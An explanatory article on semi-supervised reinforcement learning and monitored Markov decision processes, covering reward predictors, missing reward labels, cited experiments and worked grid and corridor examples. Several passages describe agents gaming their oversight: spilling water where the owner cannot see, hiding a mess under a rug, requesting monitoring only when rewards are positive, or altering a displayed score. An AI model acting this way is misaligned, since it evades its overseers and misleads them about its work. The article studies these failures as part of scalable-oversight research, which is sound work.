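# Learning reward predictors from partly observed rewards, and how they generalise to unvisited states

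## Reinforcement learning when most rewards are hidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most standard methods assume that the agent observes the reward after every action. In practice, the reward may come from a person who is often busy, a sensor that covers only part of a building, or a test that is too expensive to run each time.

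In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent observes only some of its rewards, although all of them count. A common approach is to fit a reward predictor (many papers say "reward model") to the observed rewards and use its estimates in place of the hidden ones. The main question in this field is how accurate these estimates are in states where no reward was supplied.

### States, rewards and values

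A household robot that waters plants makes a convenient example. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, built a simulated one that moves around a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants. Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- States: here, where the robot is, where the plants stand and how dry each one is.
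- Actions: move in one of four directions, water, or stay put.
- A transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Chance plays a part: at each step there is a 5% probability that one of the plants dries out a little.
- A reward function r(s, a): +1 for watering a plant that needs it, −1 for watering one that is already wet, −0.2 for pouring water on the floor.
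- A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a reward k steps away is worth γ^k times an immediate one, which keeps the sum of infinitely many rewards finite. With γ = 0.99, watering a plant a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as watering it now.

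A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow. Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, is based on this equation. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the best current estimate for the next state. If the reward is hidden, the algorithm cannot compute this target and so cannot make the update.

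### All rewards count, but the agent sees only some

Let O be 1 on steps where the agent sees the reward and 0 on steps where it does not. Steps with O = 1 are labelled data, and the rest are unlabelled. The agent's performance is the expected discounted sum of all its rewards, whether or not it sees them. Regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, also includes losses on steps where the reward is hidden.

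Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the point with a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no bad score, but the spill is just as undesirable. The robot therefore shouldn't treat missing feedback as neutral, and it can't do its chores better by avoiding the owner or breaking the sensors. Treating the owner's later complaint about the wet floor as a delayed reward doesn't solve the problem, because the complaint may never come if the water dries first or the robot learns to spill only where the owner doesn't look. Parisi and colleagues instead put a separate process, the monitor, between the agent and its rewards. The monitor determines what the agent sees but doesn't affect how well the agent has done its chores.

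Reward labels can be missing because, for example, human supervisors are never available in the evening, instruments have limited coverage, or training ends before the agent has seen every state it will encounter in use (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*).

This situation, sparse reward observation, is easy to confuse with sparse reward. In a sparse-reward task the agent sees every reward, but nearly all of them are zero. A chess program, for example, might get 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move. The agent can learn from those zeros because it sees them, whereas a hidden reward could have any value.

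*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show that this difference changes which methods work. A small coin lies near the agent at one end, and a large coin lies far away at the other. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods start with optimistic guesses about everything and correct them through experience. Here, an agent using such a method walks to the near coin and sees no reward, so it doesn't revise its guess and keeps collecting the small coin indefinitely. Adding informative rewards to every empty cell doesn't help. Even if each empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small one, because that ends the penalties sooner.

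Partially observed states are a different problem from hidden rewards. If the watering robot's camera can't tell wet soil from dry, the robot doesn't know which state it is in, though it may still see every reward. When only the rewards are hidden, the robot knows its state and can explore freely, but it can't judge what it has done. Many papers study missing state information. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), for example, estimates the process by which observations drop out and gives guarantees for the resulting policy. This work helps an agent identify its state, which the agent already knows if only its rewards are hidden. A task can have both problems.

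### Unlabelled states and unvisited states

Suppose the home has moisture sensors only in the left half of the room, an arrangement that Mohammedalamen and Bowling also simulated. The robot roams the whole room. In the right half, it sees plants, waters them and records the soil turning wet, but it never observes a reward. The robot has never entered the conservatory next door.

The robot has visited the right half of the room, but the rewards there are unlabelled, and it has never visited the conservatory. In the right half, the only missing term in the Bellman equation is r(s, a), because the robot's records are enough to estimate the transition function. In the conservatory, both the reward and the transition function are missing. An action the robot has never tried in a familiar state poses the same problem, because the data don't show where that action leads.

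If a reward predictor is accurate, the unlabelled steps on the right become as useful as labelled ones. In the conservatory, even a perfect predictor gives the robot no information about what its actions will lead to. Visited states are also recorded, unlike unvisited ones, so an engineer can measure how much the unlabelled states differ from the labelled ones, and a person can score some of them later.

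### How labels go missing

Labels may be assigned at random, so that each step, or each whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), has the same probability of being labelled, whatever happens in it. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random", and *Controllable Missingness from Uncontrollable Missingness* (2022) notes that it leaves an analysis unbiased whether or not anyone fills in the missing values. The agent is then very likely to see a label for any state it visits often. If each step has a 10% chance of being labelled, the chance that fifty visits to the same state all go unlabelled is about 0.5%.

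In other tasks, the agent's choices determine which reward labels it gets. It may have an action that requests the reward, usually with a penalty, or it may first have to do something, such as push the button in the corridor. The labels are no longer a representative sample of the agent's behaviour, but the agent can correct this by requesting labels elsewhere. Deciding where a request is worth the penalty is a separate research problem.

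Whether a reward is labelled can also depend on the state, as in the half-sensored room, and this is the hardest case. The probability of a label is zero on the right side of the room, so the robot never gets one there, whatever it does and however often it visits. Two reward functions that agree on the left and disagree on the right would produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell from the data which is true.

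Kazemipour and colleagues conclude more generally that if even one reward can never be observed, nobody can guarantee that the agent will reach the best policy. In their illustration, an agent chooses between three directions. One leads to a snake and another to gold. The third leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never see which, so it cannot learn which direction is best. An assumption from outside the data can stand in for the missing reward, for instance that plants on the right deserve water for the same reasons as plants on the left. A reward predictor supplies such an assumption, whether or not its designer stated it.

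The problem is more complicated when the chance of a label depends on the reward itself. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give examples from medicine and marketing. Patients with worsening symptoms are more likely to skip a health questionnaire. In online advertising, a customer may click an ad on a phone and buy on a computer, so records of valuable purchases get lost while records of "no purchase" stay complete.

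The resulting bias remains even among rewards for the same state and action. The average of the labelled rewards equals the true average plus a bias term, which is the covariance between the reward and its chance of being labelled, divided by the average chance of a label. For example, suppose half the people who see an advert buy nothing and the other half spend 10, and the system records every non-purchase but only one purchase in five. The true average is 5, but the labelled average is about 1.7. With more data of the same kind, the labelled average would still converge to about 1.7.

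*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025), which deals with missing states and assumes rewards are observed, calls this the most challenging of the three standard patterns of missing data. Yet Wei and colleagues can correct for it under certain conditions. They use the next state as a clue to the missing reward, much as a later blood test hints at how a patient felt on the day of the skipped questionnaire. One of their conditions is that every combination of state, action and reward has some chance of being labelled. The right half of the room violates that condition, so a region with no labels at all is still the harder of the two problems.

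### Origin of the problem

The term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", as used here, comes from an informal essay that Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, published in May 2016. Christiano divided an agent's experience into labelled episodes, in which it sees its rewards, and unlabelled episodes, in which it does not. The goal is still a policy that earns high reward in both. He described a random version, in which each episode has a small probability of being labelled, and an active version, in which the agent requests labels.

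For the active version, Christiano proposed minimising the score N + 1000F, where N is the number of training episodes and F is the number of requests for feedback. An algorithm that learned the task in 20,000 episodes with 50 requests would score 70,000, which is worse than the 65,000 scored by one that took 60,000 episodes but made only 5 requests. The factor of 1000 is stipulated, but it suits settings where running more episodes is much easier than getting a person's attention.

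A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the idea part of a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. The paper, which Christiano co-authored, drew heavily on the essay. It presented semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for what it called scalable oversight, which means supervising an agent when properly evaluating its work takes too much time or effort to do often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot whose designers want to maximise, roughly, how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training episode, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those signals don't always track the real aim.

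They proposed keeping the hard-to-obtain evaluation as the true reward, showing it to the agent only rarely, and letting the agent learn which easily observed signals predict it and under what conditions. They also expected this to make the agent more honest. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, visible dirt stops predicting the true score, so an agent that depends on such signals has a reason not to corrupt them. The argument seems sound if the true evaluation is reliable enough to detect the hidden mess, since otherwise the robot would be rewarded for hiding it.

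Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that unlabelled episodes are useful beyond reward prediction, because they contain information about how the environment responds to actions. This information makes Bellman updates more accurate and improves any model of the environment the agent is learning.

They suggested starting with cart-pole balancing or pendulum swing-up, two standard control tasks. The agent would see the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and the test was whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward on all of them. They thought success quite likely because the rewards are so simple. They suggested Atari video games next, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests for the reward, such as on the frames in which an enemy ship explodes, or by learning to read the score on the screen. In harder variants, the agent could alter the displayed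 score without changing the real one, or would have to pause the game to see its score. After that they wanted tasks with more complex rewards, preferably in the real world, with people providing the rewards directly if learning needed few enough of them.

Others soon took up the idea. In December 2016, Finn, Yu and colleagues also used the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which was motivated by the difficulty of measuring rewards in real-world settings. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The agents had no access to the reward function. Instead, people compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour and picked the better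 one.

### Two simple baselines

Before building a reward predictor, one can try a standard algorithm on incomplete rewards by either discarding the unlabelled steps or treating their missing rewards as zero.

One option is to discard the steps whose rewards are hidden. If the labelled steps are chosen at random, the agent still learns towards the right objective, but slowly. With labels on 10% of steps, it needs about ten times as much experience for the same number of updates, and it loses everything it could have learned about the environment from the other steps. Amodei and colleagues treated discarding as the baseline that any method should beat.

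Discarding unlabelled steps causes a less obvious problem when the labels depend on the agent's choices. Parisi and colleagues used a three-by-three grid in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can observe its reward on any step for a penalty of 0.2. The best policy walks to the goal without observing any rewards. But an agent that updates only on labelled steps never learns the value of moving without observing, so it ends up taking the penalty on every move. In another version of the grid, a button switches the monitoring on and off. While it is off, the agent makes no updates, so its estimates stay at their starting values and it moves at random. The watering robot would have the same problem throughout the right half of its room. If labels depend on the reward itself, discarding gives the biased average of 1.7 from the advertising example.

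If each step's reward is labelled at random with probability p and missing rewards are counted as zero, the expected recorded reward is p times the true one. Policies keep their ranking, so the best policy is still the best given enough data. However, the signal is noisier, and any costs the agent always sees, such as electricity, weigh too heavily against the shrunken rewards.

Outside that case, the zeros distort the task. Suppose the watering robot loses 0.2 reward each time it asks to see its reward. Watering a dry plant gives a recorded total of 0.8 if the robot asks and 0 if it doesn't, so it asks whenever it does something good. Drowning a wet plant gives −1.2 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, so it learns that it can do harm without a recorded penalty by not asking. The grid agents of Parisi and colleagues likewise walked straight over cells with a penalty of −10 while unmonitored,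 and asked for monitoring when a positive reward was due. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that both baselines also fall short when neural networks replace the tables of values used in the small grids.

With state-dependent labels, every action in the right half of the room gets a recorded reward of zero, so watering a thirsty plant there seems pointless and drowning one seems harmless. The problem is worse in tasks with mostly negative rewards, because the unmonitored region then looks like the best place to be. Replacing zero with another constant still makes unmonitored states look too good where the true reward is below the constant and too bad where it is above. A low constant can be useful as a form of caution in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. However, it still assigns the same reward to a thirsty plant and a drowned one.

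## Training a reward predictor and filling in missing rewards

A reward predictor gives an estimate that depends on the state and action, unlike a constant. For example, the watering robot can learn from its rewards in the left half of the room that dry plants need water and wet ones don't, and apply this in the right half.

### The algorithm, step by step

The agent first acts and stores each step: the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and, if it saw one, the reward r. The steps with a reward are the training data for the predictor, r̂(s, a), which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the observed rewards. For numerical rewards, the usual measure of closeness is the squared error, averaged over the n labelled steps:

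L = (1/n) · Σ (r − r̂(s, a))²

In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) trained a network to predict rewards using data from an agent that moved at random.

If the reward can only be 1 (success) or 0 (failure), fitting the predictor becomes a classification problem. The network outputs a probability of success, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

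L = −(1/n) · Σ [r · log r̂(s, a) + (1 − r) · log(1 − r̂(s, a))]

This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the true label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a prediction of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The trained predictor then supplies an estimate for every unlabelled step. The filled-in reward, r̃, equals r where the agent saw the reward and r̂(s, a) where it did not. Q-learning uses it in the ordinary way, with a step size η:

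target = r̃ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (target − Q(s, a))

When predictions replace only the missing rewards, labelled steps produce the same updates as they did without predictions, and unlabelled steps can produce updates too. Some methods also use predictions where the true reward is known, which puts all steps on the same scale. Otherwise, a predictor that is 0.1 too high makes unlabelled steps look 0.1 better than they should compared with labelled ones.

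As the policy improves, the agent keeps reaching new states, collecting new labels and refitting the predictor. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so fitting the predictor once is often enough.

When refitting the predictor, the designer must decide whether to train it on its own earlier estimates. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* describes the same choice for missing states. Learning only from observed data wastes partial records, but learning from filled-in data can be self-reinforcing, because the filled-in data seem to support the model that generated them.

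Prediction errors also accumulate over time. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, the estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 per step can add up to 1, the same as the reward for watering a plant.

### A corridor with one hidden reward

Suppose a solar-powered robot starts in cell 2 of a five-cell corridor and can move left or right. The episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. Its reward for entering a cell is the number of units of light in that cell, minus 4 for the energy the move takes. The robot isn't given this rule. It can measure the light in every cell, but it never observes its reward for entering cell 3.

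| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Reward for entering | +2 | −1 | −2 (hidden) | −3 | +7 |

The designer chooses a predictor of the form r̂ = w₀ + w₁ · light. Setting w₀ = −4 and w₁ = 1 matches all four visible rewards, so the squared error is zero. Cell 3 has 2 units of light, so its predicted reward is −2.

With γ = 0.9, the values follow from the right-hand end of the corridor backwards:

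- Moving right from cell 4 is worth 7, and the episode ends.
- Moving right from cell 3 is worth −3 + 0.9 × 7 = 3.3.
- Moving right from cell 2 is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 0.97, where −2 is the filled-in reward.
- Moving left from cell 2 is worth 2.

The robot therefore goes left, which is the best choice. If it counted the hidden reward as zero, moving right would seem to be worth 2.97, and the robot would go right and lose 1.03 compared with the best policy. If it discarded the unlabelled step, it would never update its estimate for moving right from cell 2, so its choice would depend on that estimate's initial value.

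The robot goes left whenever the prediction is below −0.97, so an error matters only if it changes which action looks best.

The correct answer came from the assumption that light affects reward the same way in every cell. A predictor with a separate entry for each cell would also fit the four labels perfectly, but its entry for cell 3 would stay at its starting value. Both predictors have zero error on the labelled cells, so that error can't be used to choose between them for cell 3.

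All this assumes that the robot has visited cell 3. If it had started some episodes on each side of cell 3 but never entered it, it would have no light reading to put into the predictor. It also wouldn't know that cell 3 leads to cell 4, so the 3.3 in the calculation would be missing.

### One label per step or one per episode

It is often easier to score a whole episode than each step in it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how to fit a per-step predictor to such scores. They choose the predictor whose rewards, added up over an episode, come closest to the observed total R:

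L = Σ over episodes (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

Here H is the number of steps in an episode. The method fits the predictor on half of the episodes, fills in a reward for every step in the other half, and passes that half to any offline algorithm that requires a reward at each step.

In the corridor, episode totals would reveal even the hidden reward. Ignoring discounting, an episode that runs right from cell 2 earns −2 − 3 + 7 = 2, and one that runs right from cell 3 earns −3 + 7 = 4. The difference, −2, is the reward for entering cell 3. This works because the two episodes share every step but one. If every episode followed the same path, the data would determine only the sum of the rewards along it.

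Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted value of any policy differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of episodes and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. If the policy does something that the data never contain, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

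Earlier analyses seemed to require coverage of whole episodes, a much stronger condition. Suppose each episode has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the actions don't affect the next state. The data come from choosing between the two actions at random with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C = 2. But only one episode in 1,024 has that exact sequence of ten actions, so the same ratio for whole episodes is 1,024.

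The proof therefore shows that, with good coverage, episode labels are not exponentially worse than step labels. They may still be much worse, since H^(3/2) is 1,000 for a hundred-step episode. The guarantee for the final policy also requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, because the predictor is fixed before the policy is learned.

Step labels have sometimes had a clear advantage in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained predictors to judge language models' solutions to mathematics problems, and step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data tested. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the totals. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses labels that arrive every k steps, which suits tasks where checking a single step requires an expert.

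### Robot-arm experiments from 2020

Two DeepMind papers tested the whole procedure on recorded data from a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put a block in a box, insert one object into another, slide an object, and stack a toy banana. Its input came from cameras, and the true reward was 1 whenever the task was solved and 0 otherwise.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, used no reward labels in training. For each task, they marked 161 to 298 successful episodes out of 8,000 recorded ones as demonstrations. Their method, ORIL, trains a classifier to output 1 for states from demonstrations and 0 for states from the other episodes, then uses the classifier's outputs as rewards for the entire dataset.

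This resembles counting missing rewards as zero and has a similar flaw, because about a quarter of all episodes were successes, and most of those were among the episodes the classifier learned to score as 0. To counter this, ORIL adjusts the loss to allow for hidden successes among the unlabelled episodes. It also trains the classifier on only half of the unlabelled episodes, so that it can't memorise which ones lacked a label.

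The researchers compared ORIL with imitating the demonstrations and with using "flat" rewards, which are 1 for every demonstration step and 0 for every other step, and need no trained predictor. They also trained an agent on the true rewards.

| Task | Imitation | Flat rewards | ORIL | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
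| Stack banana | 129 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

In the box task, a predictor made almost no difference. In the insertion and slide tasks, flat rewards did worse than imitation, and ORIL did much better than both. This is probably because a predictor gives similar scores to similar states, so a success in an unlabelled episode can still score well if it looks like a success in a demonstration.

ORIL's scores rose as the researchers added unlabelled episodes, but the effect depended on the episodes' quality. When they doubled the dataset for four simulated movement tasks by adding episodes from poor policies, ORIL's score rose by 10% and 1% on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The score of an agent that imitated all the data fell by 20% to 37%.

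*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared step labels with episode labels on the same four tasks. Episode labels show that an episode succeeded but not when, so the researchers assumed that each demonstration has reward 0 up to some time t₀ and reward 1 afterwards. This method had 181 to 371 labelled episodes per task, while the step-label method had only 16 to 47, with the reward given at every step.

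Both methods came close to the performance of an agent with the true rewards, at least on several tasks, while imitation reached only a third to two thirds of it. The researchers concluded that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but help with only 20 to 50. The comparison doesn't account for the effort of labelling every step in episodes of up to 400 steps.

These numbers also exclude the 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers annotated to choose among versions of the predictors. That is more episodes than the step-label method had for training.

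Step labels worked well only when combined with unlabelled episodes, whose steps the researchers again marked as zero. Without those episodes, the policies sometimes did worse than imitation, and even eight times as many labels seldom closed the gap. The zeros were mostly correct because each episode ended 20 steps after the task was solved, so few steps had a reward of 1. Marking unlabelled steps as zero would work less well in tasks where nonzero rewards are common.

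Konyushkova and colleagues also found that some predictors with low accuracy scores still led to good policies. This depended on the learning algorithm. Their algorithm copies recorded actions and uses the estimated values only to decide which ones to copy, so a wrong reward can't lead it far from the data. They also tried D4PG, which optimises its actions directly against the estimated values. With predicted rewards, D4PG failed completely on all four tasks, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of them with the true rewards.

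### What unlabelled data can add

An algorithm can learn about transitions from unlabelled steps without filling in their missing rewards. In *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the Bellman equation into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They estimate the reward from only the n labelled episodes, and the value of what follows from all n + N episodes, labelled or not.

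Their bound on the loss compared with the best policy has a reward term and a transition term. With n labelled and N unlabelled episodes, the reward term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the transition term in proportion to 1/√(n + N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding 900 unlabelled episodes to 100 labelled ones cuts the transition term to about a third of its size and leaves the reward term unchanged. In simulations, keeping the unlabelled episodes always beat discarding them, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

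Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to the hospital records of 4,295 people with multiple sclerosis. The reward was based on a disability score from 0 to 10, which was missing for 37% to 44% of patients in any six-month period, although their treatments and other data were recorded. The estimated average disability was 2.12 for the policy that used all transitions and 2.30 for the policy that used only labelled periods. This difference is small, the paper gives no margin of error for it, and the evaluation scores each period separately instead of following patients under the new policy. The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled episodes come from the same distribution and that missingness doesn't depend on the reward itself.

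Unlabelled data can improve the reward predictor itself only under an additional assumption, usually that similar states have similar rewards or that states form clusters that each have a single reward. Two techniques from image classification rely on assumptions of this kind.

The first is pseudo-labelling, in which the predictor labels some of the unlabelled steps and the training procedure treats labels with confidence above a threshold as real. To limit how much a predictor reinforces its own errors, Konyushkova and colleagues split their episodes in half, trained a predictor on each half, and had each predictor label the half it hadn't seen. Repeating this barely improved the best policies, but it did improve the worst ones, so the choice of settings mattered less.

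The second technique, consistency training, needs no labels. It alters the same input in two ways, for instance by shifting a camera image slightly and by adding noise, and penalises the predictor if its two outputs differ. The watering robot's predictor would learn that a dimmer image of a plant doesn't change how much water the plant needs. The two outputs can match and still be wrong, because consistency training doesn't compare them with the true reward.

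In *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Huang and Sun (2025) train a reward predictor on tasks with sparse rewards. All the rewards are observed, but they use only the nonzero ones as labels and treat the zeros as missing. For each zero-reward step, the predictor assigns a probability to every reward value seen so far. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, that value replaces the zero in the Q-learning update. They also train the predictor to give the same answer for a slightly altered and a heavily altered version of the same state.

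The method was tested on a simulated arm that reaches for a target and on five Atari games, where the agent's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory. It scored higher than reward-conditioned policies, an earlier supervised method, on all five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, its best score was nearly twice as high. A confidence threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 worked best.

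The evidence is weaker than the doubling suggests. For three of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the comparison uses the best score reached so far, which can only go up. In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, the best score averaged 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104.

The results also don't carry over directly to hidden rewards. In these games the zeros are the true rewards, so replacing them changes the task and can change which policy is best. Hlynsson and Wiskott avoid this by keeping the true reward and adding γ · f(s′) − f(s), where f is based on their predictor's output. The agent gets a bonus for moving towards states with a higher prediction, and an earlier theorem shows that bonuses of this form leave the best policies unchanged. When rewards are hidden, there is no true value to keep, so a wrong prediction can change which policy is best. The predictor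 of Li and colleagues would have a further problem, because it can output only reward values already observed and so could never predict a new kind of penalty.

### Rewards in some environments only

In their 2016 experiments, Finn and colleagues studied a different pattern of missing labels. They assumed that a robot can observe its rewards in a few environments, such as a laboratory, and then has to keep learning in many others without them. The robot still visits states in the new environments and observes what its actions do there, but those states have no reward labels.

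The direct approach is to fit a predictor to the laboratory rewards by regression and use it everywhere. Finn and colleagues worried that such a predictor would be unreliable in the new environments because it had never been trained on their states. Their alternative, called S3G, borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour:

1. Train a policy in the labelled environments with the true rewards.
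2. Record runs of this policy and treat them as demonstrations.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled environments.
4. Adjust the reward predictor so that the demonstrations earn more than the second policy's runs.
5. Improve the second policy using the predicted rewards, and return to step 3.

Step 4 assumes that a run τ with total reward R(τ) occurs with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). The predictor is trained to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under this assumption. The true rewards affect this step only indirectly, because they influenced the policy that produced the demonstrations.

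The researchers tested S3G on simulated robots. A point-shaped robot had to get around an obstacle, an arm had to reach a target despite changes in its mass, and a two-legged "half-cheetah" had to jump over a wall. The unlabelled environments were harder. For example, the wall was 0.5 metres high instead of 0.2. The table gives success rates over a range of conditions covering both labelled and unlabelled environments.

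| Task | Policy from labelled environments | Reward regression | S3G | True rewards everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, the arm had to find its target in a camera image. S3G succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 69% for the policy trained in the labelled environments.

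Regression did worse than no further training on two of the three tasks in the table, so a poor predictor can undo what a robot has already learned. S3G improved on the original policy on all three, although it beat regression on the half-cheetah by only six percentage points.

These success rates don't directly measure how accurate the predicted rewards were. On two tasks, S3G beat an agent that had the true rewards everywhere, so its advantage there can't come from estimating those rewards more accurately. Finn and colleagues suggest that S3G's rewards were easier to learn from because they gave the agent more guidance along the way. S3G also depends on the first policy being good enough to serve as an example, and on good behaviour in the laboratory looking much like good behaviour elsewhere.

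### Correcting a wrong predictor: a medical case

None of these methods checks its filled-in rewards for systematic errors. Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2023) added such a check in *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. They wanted to learn which of two drugs, infliximab or adalimumab, to give people with inflammatory bowel disease, and whether to switch after six months. The reward was whether the patient had responded to treatment at six and at twelve months. That information was in doctors' notes, and reviewers had extracted it for only 135 of 1,272 patients.

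However, software could count how often relevant terms, such as "bowel surgery", appeared in every patient's notes. These counts are surrogates, which help predict the outcome but are not accurate enough to replace it. The method uses them in three steps.

It first trains a flexible model, such as a random forest, to predict outcomes from the surrogates, treatments and patient characteristics. Next, it corrects the predictions by comparing them with the true outcomes of labelled patients left out of training. If the model overestimates the response of women by 10 percentage points on average, the correction subtracts 10 points for women. Finally, it fits the Q-functions to the corrected predictions for the unlabelled patients, starting with the later treatment decision and working back to the earlier one.

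The correction works because the least-squares coefficients depend on the outcomes Y only through averages such as that of X · Y, where X is a patient characteristic in the Q-function. The second step chooses the corrected prediction μ so that the average of X · (Y − μ) is zero. Replacing Y with μ then leaves the coefficients the same in large samples, even if the random forest predicts individual patients' outcomes poorly. Because the response at six months also helps predict the response at twelve months, the method must also predict and correct the square of the first outcome and the product of the two outcomes.

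Sonabend-W and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with some extra corrections of the same kind, the resulting estimates are at least as precise in large samples as estimates from labelled patients alone. In simulations with the same numbers of patients, the standard error of one treatment effect fell from 0.41 to 0.26. The gain persisted when they deliberately used the wrong form for the Q-functions.

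In the hospital data, standard errors fell by half or more for nearly every coefficient. The estimates showed that adalimumab's advantage in the first six months declined with age. The 135 labelled patients alone were too few to show this. It is still unclear whether the learned treatment rule is better. Its estimated value was 0.87 (standard error 0.40), against 0.85 (standard error 0.49) for the rule learned from labelled patients only.

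The protection against a wrong model depends on the labelled patients being a random sample of all patients. A hospital can arrange this by choosing at random which records to review, but the watering robot can't sample its room at random. A correction measured in the left half of the room may therefore be wrong for the right half.

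## Regions where the reward is never shown

The watering robot never receives a reward label in the right half of its room, so it can never check its predictions there. Researchers study this situation with the monitored Markov decision process, which models the task and the supply of reward labels as separate processes.

### The environment and the monitor

The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor, which decides whether the agent sees a reward, has its own version of the same parts:

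- Monitor states: whether the owner is at home, or whether a sensor is on.
- Monitor actions: ask to see the reward, or don't ask.
- Monitor transitions: the owner leaves, or the robot presses a switch. What the robot does in the environment can change the monitor's state.
- Monitor rewards: usually a cost, such as −0.2 for each request.

On every step, the monitor either passes on the environment's reward or returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "not shown". The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of all rewards, shown or hidden.

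The monitor does not affect the environment's rewards, so a reward predictor should take only the environment's state and the robot's action as input. A reward label collected while the owner is home then also applies to the same state and action when the owner is out.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless tasks

Two reward functions are indistinguishable if, whatever policy the agent follows, both give the same probability to every possible record of states, actions and shown rewards. In the half-sensored room, all reward functions that agree on the left are indistinguishable.

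Let [r] be the set of reward functions that are indistinguishable from the true one, and let Π\*(r′) be the set of policies that are optimal for r′. The task is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every member of [r]:

⋂ Π\*(r′) ≠ ∅, taken over all r′ in [r]

A task is unsolvable if no policy is optimal for every reward function consistent with the agent's observations. The agent may follow the best policy by chance, but its observations can never confirm this. A task is hopeless if the observations rule out no reward function, for instance because the monitor never shows a reward. Any policy could then be the best one, and the agent can only avoid the monitor's penalties.

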